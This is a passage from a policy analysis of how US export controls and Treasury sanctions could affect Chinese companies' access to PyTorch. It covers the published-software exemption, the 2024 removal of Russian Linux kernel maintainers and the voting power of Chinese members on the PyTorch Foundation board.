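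These cases give the published-software exemption limited constitutional support. The *Bernstein* opinion has no force as precedent, and *Junger* binds courts in only four states. A court would probably still be hostile to a rule requiring PyTorch's American developers to get a licence before posting code on GitHub.

The cases would help much less against a narrower rule that barred Americans from sending PyTorch directly to a listed company but still let them publish it, because such a rule would restrict little speech. It would also achieve little, since the company could get the code from a mirror or from anyone else who had downloaded it. The restrictions that would most reduce a lab's access to code would therefore also face the most serious challenge in court.

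### Gun files and satellite images

BIS has already kept one kind of published file under export control. In January 2020, after years of litigation over designs for 3D-printed guns, it took over the export rules for many firearms from the State Department. It added paragraph (c) to section 734.7, which keeps certain files for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, subject to the EAR even when they are posted online.

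The paragraph applies only to electronic files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make the part. A written explanation of how a gun works is still exempt once published.

If BIS wanted to control published AI software, it could cite paragraph (c) as a model. Controls on PyTorch's source code would be harder to justify, because thousands of people read and discuss it, which is what mattered to the court in *Junger*. Model weights are more like the gun files, because nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning, and users load them into a machine to make it do something. Still, BIS added paragraph (c) for a small category of weapons files that most companies do not use, while much of American industry runs on PyTorch. The paragraph shows that BIS can make exceptions, but it is weak evidence that BIS wants one for frameworks.

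In the same month, BIS also put a kind of AI software on the Commerce Control List for the first time. The new entry, 0D521, covered programs specially designed to automate the analysis of satellite images and similar data. It applied only to programs that let users mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, in a graphical interface and then trained a neural network on those examples to find more. Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada.

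The entry had little effect on open-source developers because it applied only to software subject to the EAR. Even a program that met the whole description would no longer have been covered once its developers published it. PyTorch is also a general tool, not one specially designed for satellite images, although a company could use it to build a program that needed a licence. BIS meant this class of entries to be temporary, and each one expires after a year unless BIS extends it.

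### The exclusion for open-weight models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered published AI again in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

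BIS excluded open-weight models by using the definition of "published" in section 734.7(a). Developers could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control, at least up to 2×10²⁵ additional calculations. A closed model was also exempt if it was less capable than the best open one, because anyone who wanted to misuse it could download the open one instead.

BIS presented the exclusion as a judgement about risks and benefits that it might change, although it also described the exclusion as consistent with its general practice. At the time, it knew of no open-weight model that had passed the 10²⁶ threshold. It thought open weights helped small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation tools. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and that the government would keep watching for new risks.

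BIS was less interested in the code around a model. It observed that model architectures and supporting code are often already public or fairly easy to reverse engineer. It reasoned that a hostile country with both still could not use an advanced model without its weights, or train its own without thousands of advanced chips. This resembles the argument that chips are the limiting factor for Chinese labs, and it suggests that BIS officials saw little to gain from controlling frameworks.

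The Diffusion Rule never had much practical effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in force and that Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the control on model weights entirely but kept a few of the rule's provisions on chips.

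Published weights have therefore lost both the exclusion that BIS wrote specifically for them and the control that made it necessary. Like PyTorch, they now depend on the general exemption for published software. The Commerce Department does not need the Diffusion Rule to restrict particular AI models. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the department had placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and was about to lift them to restore users' access. Both models are closed, so the episode does not test the exemption.

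### How quickly the rules could change

The Linux Foundation says in its guide that ending the exemption would be "a major shift in existing policy" and that it knows of no plans to do so. That is a fair description of policy, but BIS could end the exemption without much procedural difficulty because it is part of a regulation that BIS itself wrote. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change such regulations without asking for public comments first. BIS filed its November 2026 rule on remote access three days before the rule took effect, and invited comments afterwards. The Diffusion Rule took effect two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

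The Affiliates Rule shows how far BIS can extend its restrictions in one step, and how quickly it can reverse itself. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed organisations to any company that they own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Stakes held by different listed owners count together, and the company faces the strictest restrictions that apply to any of them (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). For example, a company owned 45% by a firm on the Military End User List, which names organisations with military ties, and 5% by a firm on the Entity List would be treated as if it were on the Entity List, assuming those restrictions were the stricter.

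The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025. During the suspension, the restrictions cover only the listed organisations and related bodies that are not legally distinct from them, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027.

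If the rule returns, some Chinese AI companies could come under Entity List restrictions without BIS naming them. They could still clone PyTorch, because the rule changes which companies count as listed, not which software is subject to the EAR. They would lose private patches, unpublished tools and paid help from American firms. Cautious American companies might also refuse to deal with Chinese customers whose ownership they could not trace, including some the rule did not cover.

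BIS's regulatory agenda for July 2026 included an export control plan for AI technology, according to MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026), and BIS hoped to issue it within the year. The November rule on remote access may be that plan, or a part of it. That rule covers chips and the data centres that house them, and Morrison Foerster lists no change to the published-software exemption among the rule's main provisions.

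Senator Hawley's bill from January 2025 would go further than any of these rules. Besides its import and export bans, it would stop American companies from investing in Chinese AI and from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. The research ban could cause PyTorch more trouble than the export ban. When an American maintainer helps an Alibaba engineer improve a change to PyTorch, the two are arguably doing AI research together, even though everything they write is public. BIS's exemption would not protect them, because a regulation cannot permit what an act of Congress forbids. They would have to rely on the First Amendment or on an exception in the law itself. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

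## What financial sanctions would add

The exemption for published software is part of the Commerce Department's export rules. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, works under different laws, and its rules contain no exemption as broad. If the Treasury put a Chinese company on its SDN List, the company's engineers could probably still copy PyTorch, but a maintainer in California might break the law by discussing a bug with them, even in public.

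Open-source projects had little reason to think about OFAC until the US sanctioned Russian technology companies whose employees wrote open-source code. Their main source of advice is the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source*, published in January 2025, three months after the Linux project removed a group of Russian maintainers.

### How the SDN List differs from the Entity List

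A company on the Entity List faces no OFAC restrictions unless the Treasury separately adds it to the SDN List. The Entity List restricts the supply of particular items, whereas the SDN List bars Americans from paying a listed company, trading goods or services with it, or signing contracts with it, including contracts about intellectual property. The Linux Foundation warns that SDN restrictions often extend to almost any interaction, including ordinary work in an open-source community.

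Liability under financial sanctions is strict, so a maintainer who helps an anonymous contributor could be fined even without knowing that the contributor works for a listed company. Several export restrictions, by contrast, depend on what people know.

Sanctions also cover any company in which listed parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed. BIS has suspended its similar Affiliates Rule, but OFAC's rule is in force. If the Treasury listed Alibaba, for example, sanctions would immediately cover its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud, which has a seat on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board.

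OFAC also sanctions some entire countries and regions, such as Iran and Crimea. China is not one of them, so a Chinese lab would come under sanctions only if the Treasury listed it or its owners.

### The exemption for information

Most OFAC programmes exempt the import and export of "informational materials". Congress wrote this exemption into the main sanctions statute in 1988 to protect the exchange of books, films and similar works. The Treasury therefore cannot repeal it by regulation, as BIS could with the published-software exemption.

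The Linux Foundation believes that OFAC generally treats open-source code as informational material. However, the exemption for such material covers only code that already exists. If a programmer at a listed company sends in an unsolicited fix for a memory bug, the project's developers may judge it on its merits, change it and add it to their code, and the programmer may watch them do so. But they should not write back to ask how the bug arises or suggest a better solution, because that exchange could count as a service to the listed company. Asking the programmer to write something new would also fall outside the exemption.

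Some unsolicited code could also cause problems. The foundation imagines a sanctioned chip maker, AcmeSDN, that contributes a driver to make its processor work with a project's software. Accepting the driver would probably be a problem because it directly benefits the company's product. It would still be a problem if AcmeSDN paid a developer in an unsanctioned country to submit the driver. The foundation also describes a common pattern in which a project blocks a developer and then receives nearly the same patch from another email address. It advises projects to treat the second patch like the first.

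Many projects ask contributors to sign a licence agreement that sets out the rights they grant over their code. Because this is a contract about intellectual property, a project that requires one cannot accept contributors from a listed company.

The Linux Foundation admits it is interpreting the rules by analogy because OFAC has issued no clear guidance on open-source work. It repeats this in *Key Points for Developers*, a standing page for its projects. Under strict liability and without clear guidance, a cautious project is likely to refuse more than the law requires.

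### The removal of Russian maintainers from Linux

On 18 October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable releases and works for the Linux Foundation, deleted eleven Russian developers from MAINTAINERS, the file that lists who is responsible for each part of the kernel's code. He cited "various compliance requirements" and wrote that the developers could return if they provided sufficient documentation. According to The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*, he did not specify which requirements or what documents. Two days later the change went to Linus Torvalds with other updates, without the usual review.

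Ten of the eleven had Russian email addresses. Some were at companies, namely SberDevices (a subsidiary of the state-owned Sberbank), Open Mobile Platform (which develops a Russian mobile operating system), NetUP and Metrotek. One was at Moscow State University, and others were personal addresses. The developers had maintained fairly obscure parts of the kernel, such as drivers for television tuners and support for one Acer laptop.

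The eleventh, Serge Semin, used a Gmail address and had the most responsibilities. He appears eight times in the deleted entries, which the mailing-list thread *MAINTAINERS* (2024) reproduces. Only two of the eight covered chips from Baikal Electronics, a Russian processor company, and most of the others covered designs from Western firms such as the American company Synopsys.

In a farewell message, later reposted as *Official statement regarding recent Greg’ commit 6e90b675cf942e from Serge Semin*, Semin wrote that he had asked a senior maintainer the reason for the commit and received only a few phrases, including "sanctions" and advice to talk to his company's lawyer. He wrote that he had no company lawyer because his kernel work had been voluntary for over a year. He objected most to the project acting without telling those affected or thanking them.

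Another kernel developer, James Bottomley (2024), gave the fullest explanation in a reply to Semin on 24 October. He apologised for how the project had handled the removals and summarised its legal advice, which was that nobody could stay in the MAINTAINERS file if their company was on the SDN List, subject to an OFAC programme, or owned by a company on the list. Semin's employer was on the list, and the "documentation" Kroah-Hartman wanted was proof that an employer was not. Users of Open Source Stack Exchange identified the employer as Baikal, whose address Semin had used for kernel work as recently as February 2024. Bottomley added that much of the kernel's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the US, and that he hoped the Treasury would not also require the project to remove existing patches.

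The developers lost their official role but could still propose changes. When Mingcong Bai complained on the mailing list, Kroah-Hartman replied privately that the change affected only maintainers, and Bai published the reply. heise's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* points out that most kernel developers are not maintainers, and anyone can submit a patch. Maintainers decide which patches get in. *Open Source Is Not Local Source, and the Case for Global Cooperation* (Brock, 2025) reports that the project later reinstated one of the eleven after establishing that he no longer worked for his sanctioned employer.

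Semin could still send patches after this, but he wrote that his motivation to work as a volunteer "has simply vanished". He said he might still contribute commercially. The project therefore lost a volunteer who, as its leaders understood the rules, could have continued.

### How critics replied

Many kernel developers objected to the secrecy more than to the removals. Geert Uytterhoeven, a prominent maintainer, called the explanation "very vague" and feared that it would allow abuse. Kexy Biscuit submitted a patch to restore all the deleted entries, asking who would be next and whether the project still did its work in public. Torvalds refused, writing that the reason was clear and that the change was "not getting reverted" (Saran, 2024, *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked*).

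Two months later Uytterhoeven was still waiting for a public statement from the foundation's lawyers, written guidelines and an apology to those removed. He wrote in *Public statement from LF Legal etc* (2024) that the project's leaders had apparently presented the reasons for the removals beforehand, at an invitation-only meeting in Vienna. Bottomley had apologised on the mailing list by then, but said he was not speaking in an official capacity.

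Executive Order 14024, under which the Treasury listed Baikal, forbids receiving services from a listed company as well as trading with it. Other critics questioned the law, including Susi (2024), whose *Revert "MAINTAINERS"* too narrowly understood sanctions to forbid buying, selling and exchanging money, but not sending emails.

Rick Sanders (2024) examined the removals more carefully in *Linux banned Russian contributors*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports open-source projects. He considered the theory that the removals followed from Executive Order 14071, which the US had recently extended to software services. That order stops Americans from providing certain services to people in Russia, so it does not apply when a Russian contributes code to an American project. Sanders concluded that none of the Russian sanctions bars such contributions. He thought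 the removals were defensible but unnecessary, and advised the Conservancy's own projects not to copy them.

Sanders and the Linux Foundation's guidance largely agree that unsolicited patches are allowed. They differ more over the maintainer's role, which consists largely of reviewing and discussing other people's changes. If such discussion counts as a service, a listed company's employee could hardly do the job lawfully, which would be a stronger justification for the removals than the project's first explanation. Without a ruling from OFAC, neither reading is certain.

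Other projects have gone further. *Update on some maintainers / contributors* (Williams, 2025) describes how several contributors from one company lost their GitHub accounts in early 2022. They also needed those accounts to log in to the code review system of OpenBMC, which makes software for the small controllers that manage servers. Williams assumed sanctions were the reason. The project decided to keep using GitHub logins, refuse contributor agreements from listed companies and their staff, and remove the maintainers who had lost access. It left its mailing list open to them. In August 2024, OpenTofu, a tool for setting up cloud systems, removed plug-ins from all providers based in or affiliated with Russia, whether or not the Treasury had listed them. Brock called this more sweeping than the kernel's action.

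### Why Huawei's developers stayed

Chinese developers immediately asked whether the same rule applied to them. Jiaxun Yang searched OFAC's database and found Huawei in it, under a programme aimed at companies that the US links to China's military. That programme restricts investment in the companies' securities but does not put them on the SDN List. The database includes several lists, so finding a company there does not by itself show that all dealings with the company are prohibited.

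Bottomley told Yang that the lawyers were still working on a policy. In the meantime he would apply a rule of thumb, "not on the SDN list, not a problem". Ts'o (2024), in *Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer*, wrote that he was comfortable accepting patches from Huawei's engineers for ext4, the file system he maintains, and valued the engineers as members of its community. He believed the rules for Huawei made an exception for patches and conversations on a public mailing list. He was probably thinking of the export rules' exemption for published information, since a public conversation would not protect him if Huawei were on the SDN List.

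Ts'o thought it made sense to treat Russia and China differently because only Russia was fighting a war, but he added that circumstances might change if China attacked Taiwan. The kernel episode is therefore good evidence of what American projects would do after an SDN listing, but weaker evidence that the US would list a Chinese lab in peacetime.

### If the Treasury listed Huawei or an AI lab

If the Treasury put Huawei on the SDN List, its engineers could probably still copy PyTorch's source code, because the exemption for informational materials covers exports as well as imports. Whether it also covers the compiled packages that most developers install is less clear, because the Linux Foundation's guidance refers only to source code. A mirror in China could supply both either way. But Huawei's staff might well lose their GitHub accounts, because these are a service from an American company.

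Financial sanctions on Huawei would immediately hamper code review, because maintainers could no longer safely answer its engineers in public, something the export rules allow. A PyTorch maintainer could accept a bug fix from Huawei without comment but should not explain why an earlier version failed. Large changes to a framework often need many rounds of discussion, so few of Huawei's would be accepted. A Huawei employee who contributed in the evenings would probably face the same treatment as Semin.

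The PyTorch Foundation could no longer accept membership fees from a sanctioned company, because financial sanctions are designed to stop contractual payments of this kind. The Linux Foundation's 2019 assurance about Huawei's fees concerned only the Entity List, so it would not apply.

Support for Huawei's Ascend chips would be the hardest part to preserve. Code that makes PyTorch run better on Ascend closely resembles the AcmeSDN driver in the foundation's example, so maintainers would probably have to reject it. Huawei could continue to develop its own extensions outside the project. Maintainers might respond as a kernel developer did in a 2023 message, declining patches "from or relating to hardware produced by your organization". A reader of the news site LWN quoted the message in *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed* (2024). A critic in the thread *Revert "MAINTAINERS"*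 says that after receiving such a refusal, Baikal stopped contributing support for its chips and fixing unrelated bugs.

A lab such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, which trains models but does not sell chips, would lose access to less software than a chip seller would. It could still obtain PyTorch and modify it privately, as the large labs already do, but it would have more trouble getting its changes into the main version. It would also lose American customers for its paid services. American companies might stop using even its free models, because the line between a permitted download and a prohibited dealing would be unclear to them.

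### What Washington considered in 2025 and 2026

Several agencies drew up measures against Chinese AI companies in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department considered Entity List additions and circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. The White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office discussed an official warning about Chinese labs. Officials who wanted to protect innovation from regulation stopped all four measures.

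In June 2026 Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List the year before. The administration had not published the decision because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. More than 100 other companies were in the same position, and the list had not changed since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Malay Mail's (2026) version of the story. The government could therefore list DeepSeek quickly if it changed its mind.

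In July 2026 it seemed that the United States might impose financial sanctions on a Chinese AI developer. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model that matched the best American ones in several areas. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. He called distillation legitimate for making smaller, cheaper models, but not when developers do it covertly and on an industrial scale to take proprietary technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for such cases "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

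The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account of the debate that followed. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks discussing how strict the measures should be. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

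By August the administration had stepped back, mainly because American technology companies objected. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and had pressed for restrictions, would use the issue to secure their lead. The executives argued that open models speed up innovation and help defend against cyberattacks. Industry officials also did not expect harsh measures before Xi Jinping's planned September visit. The administration turned to making American models more competitive, and its voluntary framework for testing new models excluded open ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* described the treatment of Chinese models as far from settled.

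The companies were defending Americans' access to open models, and these reasons had little to do with PyTorch. The labs benefited because sanctions on them would have hurt their American users. That protection could weaken if American open models became good enough to replace the Chinese ones.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US administration had still not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation. On 21 October, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

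In November BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips. Six have links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. The seventh is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The rule requires a licence "for all items subject to the EAR", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Like other listed companies, the seven can still download PyTorch. The listing does not extend to Alibaba itself or its Qwen team.

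### Which measures would reach the code

| Measure | What happened to it | Effect on a lab's access to code on US platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Committee approved DeepSeek in 2025; still unpublished in June 2026 | None for public code; the lab would lose private code and support |
| SDN List | Bessent raised sanctions in July 2026; the administration backed off in August | Copying public source probably still legal; accounts, code review and memberships at risk |
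| Ban on US cloud companies dealing with makers of open models | Administration backed off in August 2026 | Depends on whether "cloud company" includes code hosts |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Officials stopped it in 2025 | None for downloads; US platforms might remove the lab's models |
| Supply-chain rules against Chinese models | Officials stopped them in 2025 | None for downloads, if limited to models |
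| Official warning about Chinese labs | Officials stopped it in 2025 | None |

The cloud ban is the hardest to assess, because officials never published a text. They probably had in mind rented computing power and the sale of Chinese models through American cloud services. But Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, also owns GitHub, so a ban on all business with the listed labs could close their GitHub accounts, even if the officials were thinking only of models.

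## Who controls PyTorch

Sanctions would shut Chinese companies out of project memberships and much of code review. The PyTorch Foundation sells memberships, and its board controls the project's money and brand. A separate, small group of maintainers, most of them employed by American companies, controls the code and decides which contributions to accept.

### What the foundation decides

When Meta gave up PyTorch in 2022, it promised that maintainers and contributors would keep making the technical decisions. The PyTorch Foundation's charter, last amended on 1 January 2026 and attached to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, leaves those decisions almost entirely to them.

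Under the charter, a Governing Board of members' representatives approves the budget, elects officers, sets the foundation's policies and looks after the PyTorch brand. Its only role in technical management is that it can remove or replace the lead maintainer if at least four fifths of the board approves. It cannot write the rules for contributions, decide how people become maintainers, or change the licence, so a hostile majority could not put PyTorch under a licence that excluded Chinese users.

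A second body, the Technical Advisory Council, coordinates the foundation's projects, which include PyTorch, vLLM and DeepSpeed. It also recommends where to spend money. According to the PyTorch Foundation, the council meets monthly in sessions that anyone can attend. Board meetings are normally private.

Seats depend mostly on fees. A Platinum member pays $350,000 a year, commits for two years, and appoints one person to the board and one to the council. Gold members pay $150,000 and get one board seat for every three of them, with a minimum of one. The board picks the Gold representatives from the members' nominees. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size, and share at most three seats. Every company must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs a large company at least $20,000 a year. Huawei therefore pays at least $370,000 a year for its influence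 on the board, a very small sum for a company of its size.

The Linux Foundation, an Oregon non-profit, has the final say over the members' money. It or its subsidiary LF Projects, LLC holds the trademarks. The board's policies require the Linux Foundation's approval, and changing the charter requires both its consent and the votes of two thirds of the entire board.

The charter also forbids the board to exclude members on unreasonable grounds, or on grounds it does not apply equally to everyone. This clause is part of the antitrust rules, so it is mainly meant to stop companies from shutting out competitors. For example, Nvidia could not use the board to keep out Huawei for selling rival chips. The clause would be little help against a sanctions order, because obeying the law is a reasonable ground for exclusion and would apply to any member.

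### Who decides what goes into the code

Most changes to PyTorch go to the maintainers of the part they affect, such as the optimisers or the code that spreads training over many chips. Under PyTorch's published governance rules, the core maintainers, who rank above them, settle disputes, must explain their decisions in public, and administer the project's GitHub organisation. If the core maintainers cannot agree, the lead core maintainer decides.

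Alban Desmaison has been PyTorch's lead core maintainer since May 2026. Soumith Chintala, who had led the project for years, wanted to step down, and the core maintainers met and voted for a successor, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. The maintainers handled this ordinary succession themselves, so the board's power to replace the lead looks like a safeguard for emergencies.

The core maintainers work mostly for American companies. When PyTorch announced that Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki had joined the group, five of its seven members, including Desmaison, worked at Meta. Bialecki was at Nvidia, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov was at Fireworks.ai, an American company that hosts models. Maintainers keep their role if they change jobs, so Meta cannot replace them by firing them. But none of the seven worked for a Chinese company, which supports the complaint by the China Science Daily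 reporter Zhao Guangli that technical leadership of the main frameworks lies outside China.

PyTorch's list of maintainers (PyTorch, 2026) has separate entries for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple chips but none for Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Both come under a general entry, maintained by Jiawei Li, for chips whose code is kept outside the main repository.

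### What three Chinese seats can block

Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in October 2023 at the top tier, then called Premier, and Fred Li, who runs Huawei's open-source work on computing products, took the company's board seat (PyTorch Foundation 2023). Alibaba Cloud joined as a Platinum member in May 2026 (Mitchell 2026). On 8 September, the Linux Foundation (2026) presented Alibaba Cloud again, alongside Cambricon as a new Platinum member and the payments company Ant Group as a Gold member. Cambricon received a seat on the board and another on the Technical Advisory Council (Hsiao 2026).

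Of the four, Huawei and Cambricon are on the Entity List, and Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group are not. The foundation admitted Huawei and Cambricon after BIS had listed them, Cambricon in December 2022.

At least 15 companies have seats on the PyTorch Foundation's board. The foundation's *Governing Board* lists representatives of Arm (whose Andrew Wafaa is chair), Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Snowflake, Intel, AMD, IBM, Google, Nebius, Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba Cloud, with Hugging Face representing the Gold members. Shopify became a Platinum member in July, according to *Shopify joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member* (Lagonsin, 2026), and the foundation's *Announcements* add the British cloud company Nscale in October. The total is 18 if Meta and Microsoft, which were on the founding board, and Dell, which was admitted in October 2025 (PyTorch Foundation, 2025), still have seats.

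| Decision | Votes needed with 15 seats | Votes that block it | Votes needed with 18 seats | Votes that block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision, if everyone votes | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Changing the charter | 10 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| Removing the lead maintainer | 12 | 4 | 15 | 4 |

Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon therefore cannot block any of these decisions by themselves, although they are only one vote short of blocking the removal of a lead maintainer. Ant Group could supply that vote if the board chose it as a Gold representative. The three might not need it, because the charter requires two thirds of the "entire" board for an amendment but does not use that word for removing the lead. If only the votes of those at a meeting count, three opponents could block a removal whenever 14 or fewer representatives attended.

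Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba have limited influence on the board. Any two board members can call a special meeting, and the Chinese representatives can argue for spending on test machines or events in China. But the three companies might not vote together, since Huawei and Cambricon sell competing chips and Alibaba has its own.

American companies hold 8 of the 15 seats, or 11 of 18. If they voted together, they could pass an ordinary motion, but they would be at least one vote short of changing the charter and would need several foreign votes to remove the lead maintainer.

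Under the charter, PyTorch's maintainers decide which hardware it supports next and which features enter the main code. Some of the excitement in China about Cambricon's board seat rested on the mistaken belief that the board makes those decisions. *刚刚，寒武纪拿下PyTorch最高席位，与英伟达同桌* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the board this way. The seat gives Cambricon access to the project's funders and some standing with developers, but its engineers still have to persuade reviewers.

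### How a chip plugs into PyTorch

PyTorch labels every block of numbers with the device that holds it. When a model multiplies two matrices stored on an Ascend chip, a part of PyTorch called the dispatcher reads their labels and runs the version of the operation written for that chip. The versions for Nvidia chips are in PyTorch's own repository and use CUDA.

A company whose chip the PyTorch repository does not support writes its own versions of PyTorch's operations in a separate package. It registers them under PrivateUse1, a label that PyTorch reserves for outside devices and lets the company rename. Huawei's package renames it "npu". A developer who loads the package can often move a model from Nvidia to Ascend chips by replacing "cuda" with "npu" in the code, although making it run fast takes much more work.

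The chip also needs code to reserve memory, queue work, exchange data with other chips and compile a whole model into a faster form. *Building Spyre as a Native PyTorch Device* (Simpson, 2026) describes IBM doing this for its Spyre chip. The torch-spyre package connects PyTorch's standard parts for devices, memory, queues and compilation to the chip's own software. Eleven days later, *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) announced a native PyTorch backend for Amazon's Trainium chips.

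IBM also uses PrivateUse1, so the maintainers could not remove it to cut off Huawei without breaking PyTorch support for IBM's chip. They could refuse Huawei's proposed improvements to PrivateUse1, but Huawei would still benefit from other companies' improvements.

### What Huawei and Cambricon have contributed

Huawei's Fred Li said in September 2026 that the company had helped start the Accelerator Integration Working Group, which works on PyTorch's shared interface for chips. Li credited this work with making Ascend "the first additional platform in PyTorch", a vague phrase, but also said Huawei was still working towards native support, in which PyTorch itself would develop, release and distribute the Ascend version. Three years after joining the foundation, Huawei still lacked the native support that Nvidia has. Political resistance is one possible reason, but IBM's Spyre also connects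 to PyTorch from outside, so Ascend's position is not by itself evidence of discrimination.

Cambricon's work is easier to describe. According to 凤凰网, it has contributed code to seven parts of PyTorch:

- the compiler
- the individual operations that run when a model is not compiled
- the code that manages devices
- distributed training
- mixed precision, which saves memory by storing some numbers less exactly
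- data loading
- the profiler, which shows engineers where a program spends its time

Much of this is general code that other chip makers can use. Cambricon engineer Wei Li spoke at the September conference about making PyTorch independent of any one device. The number of parts does not show how much Cambricon wrote in each, and 凤凰网 is plainly enthusiastic about the company. Still, a company that wanted only to sell chips could have kept its changes private, and Cambricon chose to put them through a review that can take months for one patch.

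Chinese involvement goes far beyond the companies with board seats and includes many smaller contributors. The Linux Foundation counts more than 250 organisations in China that contribute to the PyTorch Foundation's projects. The figure covers all six projects, including vLLM and DeepSpeed, so fewer will have worked on PyTorch itself. It also counts an organisation with one accepted bug fix the same as Huawei.

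### What a fork would cost

How much work a fork would take depends on how much the upstream project stopped providing. In the mildest case, PyTorch would keep publishing releases but refuse Chinese patches. Huawei already maintains its Ascend package separately and Alibaba Cloud runs its own version of PyTorch, so neither would start from nothing. According to 凤凰网, private branches like these have to be patched again after every upstream change and are always a little behind.

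PyTorch 2.15, released on 28 October 2026, replaced the default code for communication between Nvidia chips with a rewritten version and added new ways for chips to exchange data. A company maintaining its own communication code for Ascend chips would have to check whether that code still worked with the changed parts of PyTorch. A lab training on Nvidia chips could usually install the release unmodified.

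Chip makers would have much more work if PyTorch's maintainers dropped PrivateUse1 or changed it without regard for outside chips. They would have to maintain the dispatcher's outside interface and the matching hooks in memory management, compilation and distributed training. They would also need their own test machines to check every change, because upstream's tests would no longer catch problems for them. The job would be large but bounded, and Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba could share it.

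A complete fork would be necessary only if upstream stopped publishing altogether. The Chinese companies would then need people for the whole framework, from optimisers to documentation. PyTorch's list of maintainers names several dozen active people, with nine for distributed training alone and five for building and testing the software. Huawei could easily pay that many engineers. Replacing the other contributors would be harder, since 凤凰网 puts the total at 12,000 people from more than 2,000 institutions. The fork would have to attract its own contributors, or Chinese companies would have to do work that researchers elsewhere now do for them.

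The fork would also diverge from the original. Researchers outside China would write new models for the original, and Chinese labs would have to convert the code before running it. The fork's developers could use all the old code under its permissive licence, but they could not call the fork PyTorch without permission from the Linux Foundation, which controls the name. A Chinese body such as the OpenAtom Foundation could host the project under a new name.

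### Is American control of the foundation a lever?

The US government has no seat on the board. It could act through laws that bind the Linux Foundation or by pressuring American member companies. Its influence would depend on whether it wanted the project to exclude members, reject code contributions or block downloads.

Huawei can remain a member of the PyTorch Foundation while on the Entity List, but an SDN listing would end its membership. The foundation is not distancing itself from China in anticipation of new rules. It admitted Cambricon in the same summer that the US administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and it has scheduled a PyTorch conference in Beijing for 12 December 2026.

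The PyTorch Foundation offers members early access to unfinished technical work, which could still cause problems for listed companies. If that work ever included code that was not yet public, the foundation would need a licence to send it to Huawei or Cambricon. The project avoids most of this problem by developing its code in public.

If expelled, Huawei would lose its votes, its committee places and some prestige. Contributing does not require membership, and most of the 250 Chinese contributors hold no seat, so Huawei's engineers could still take part as individuals.

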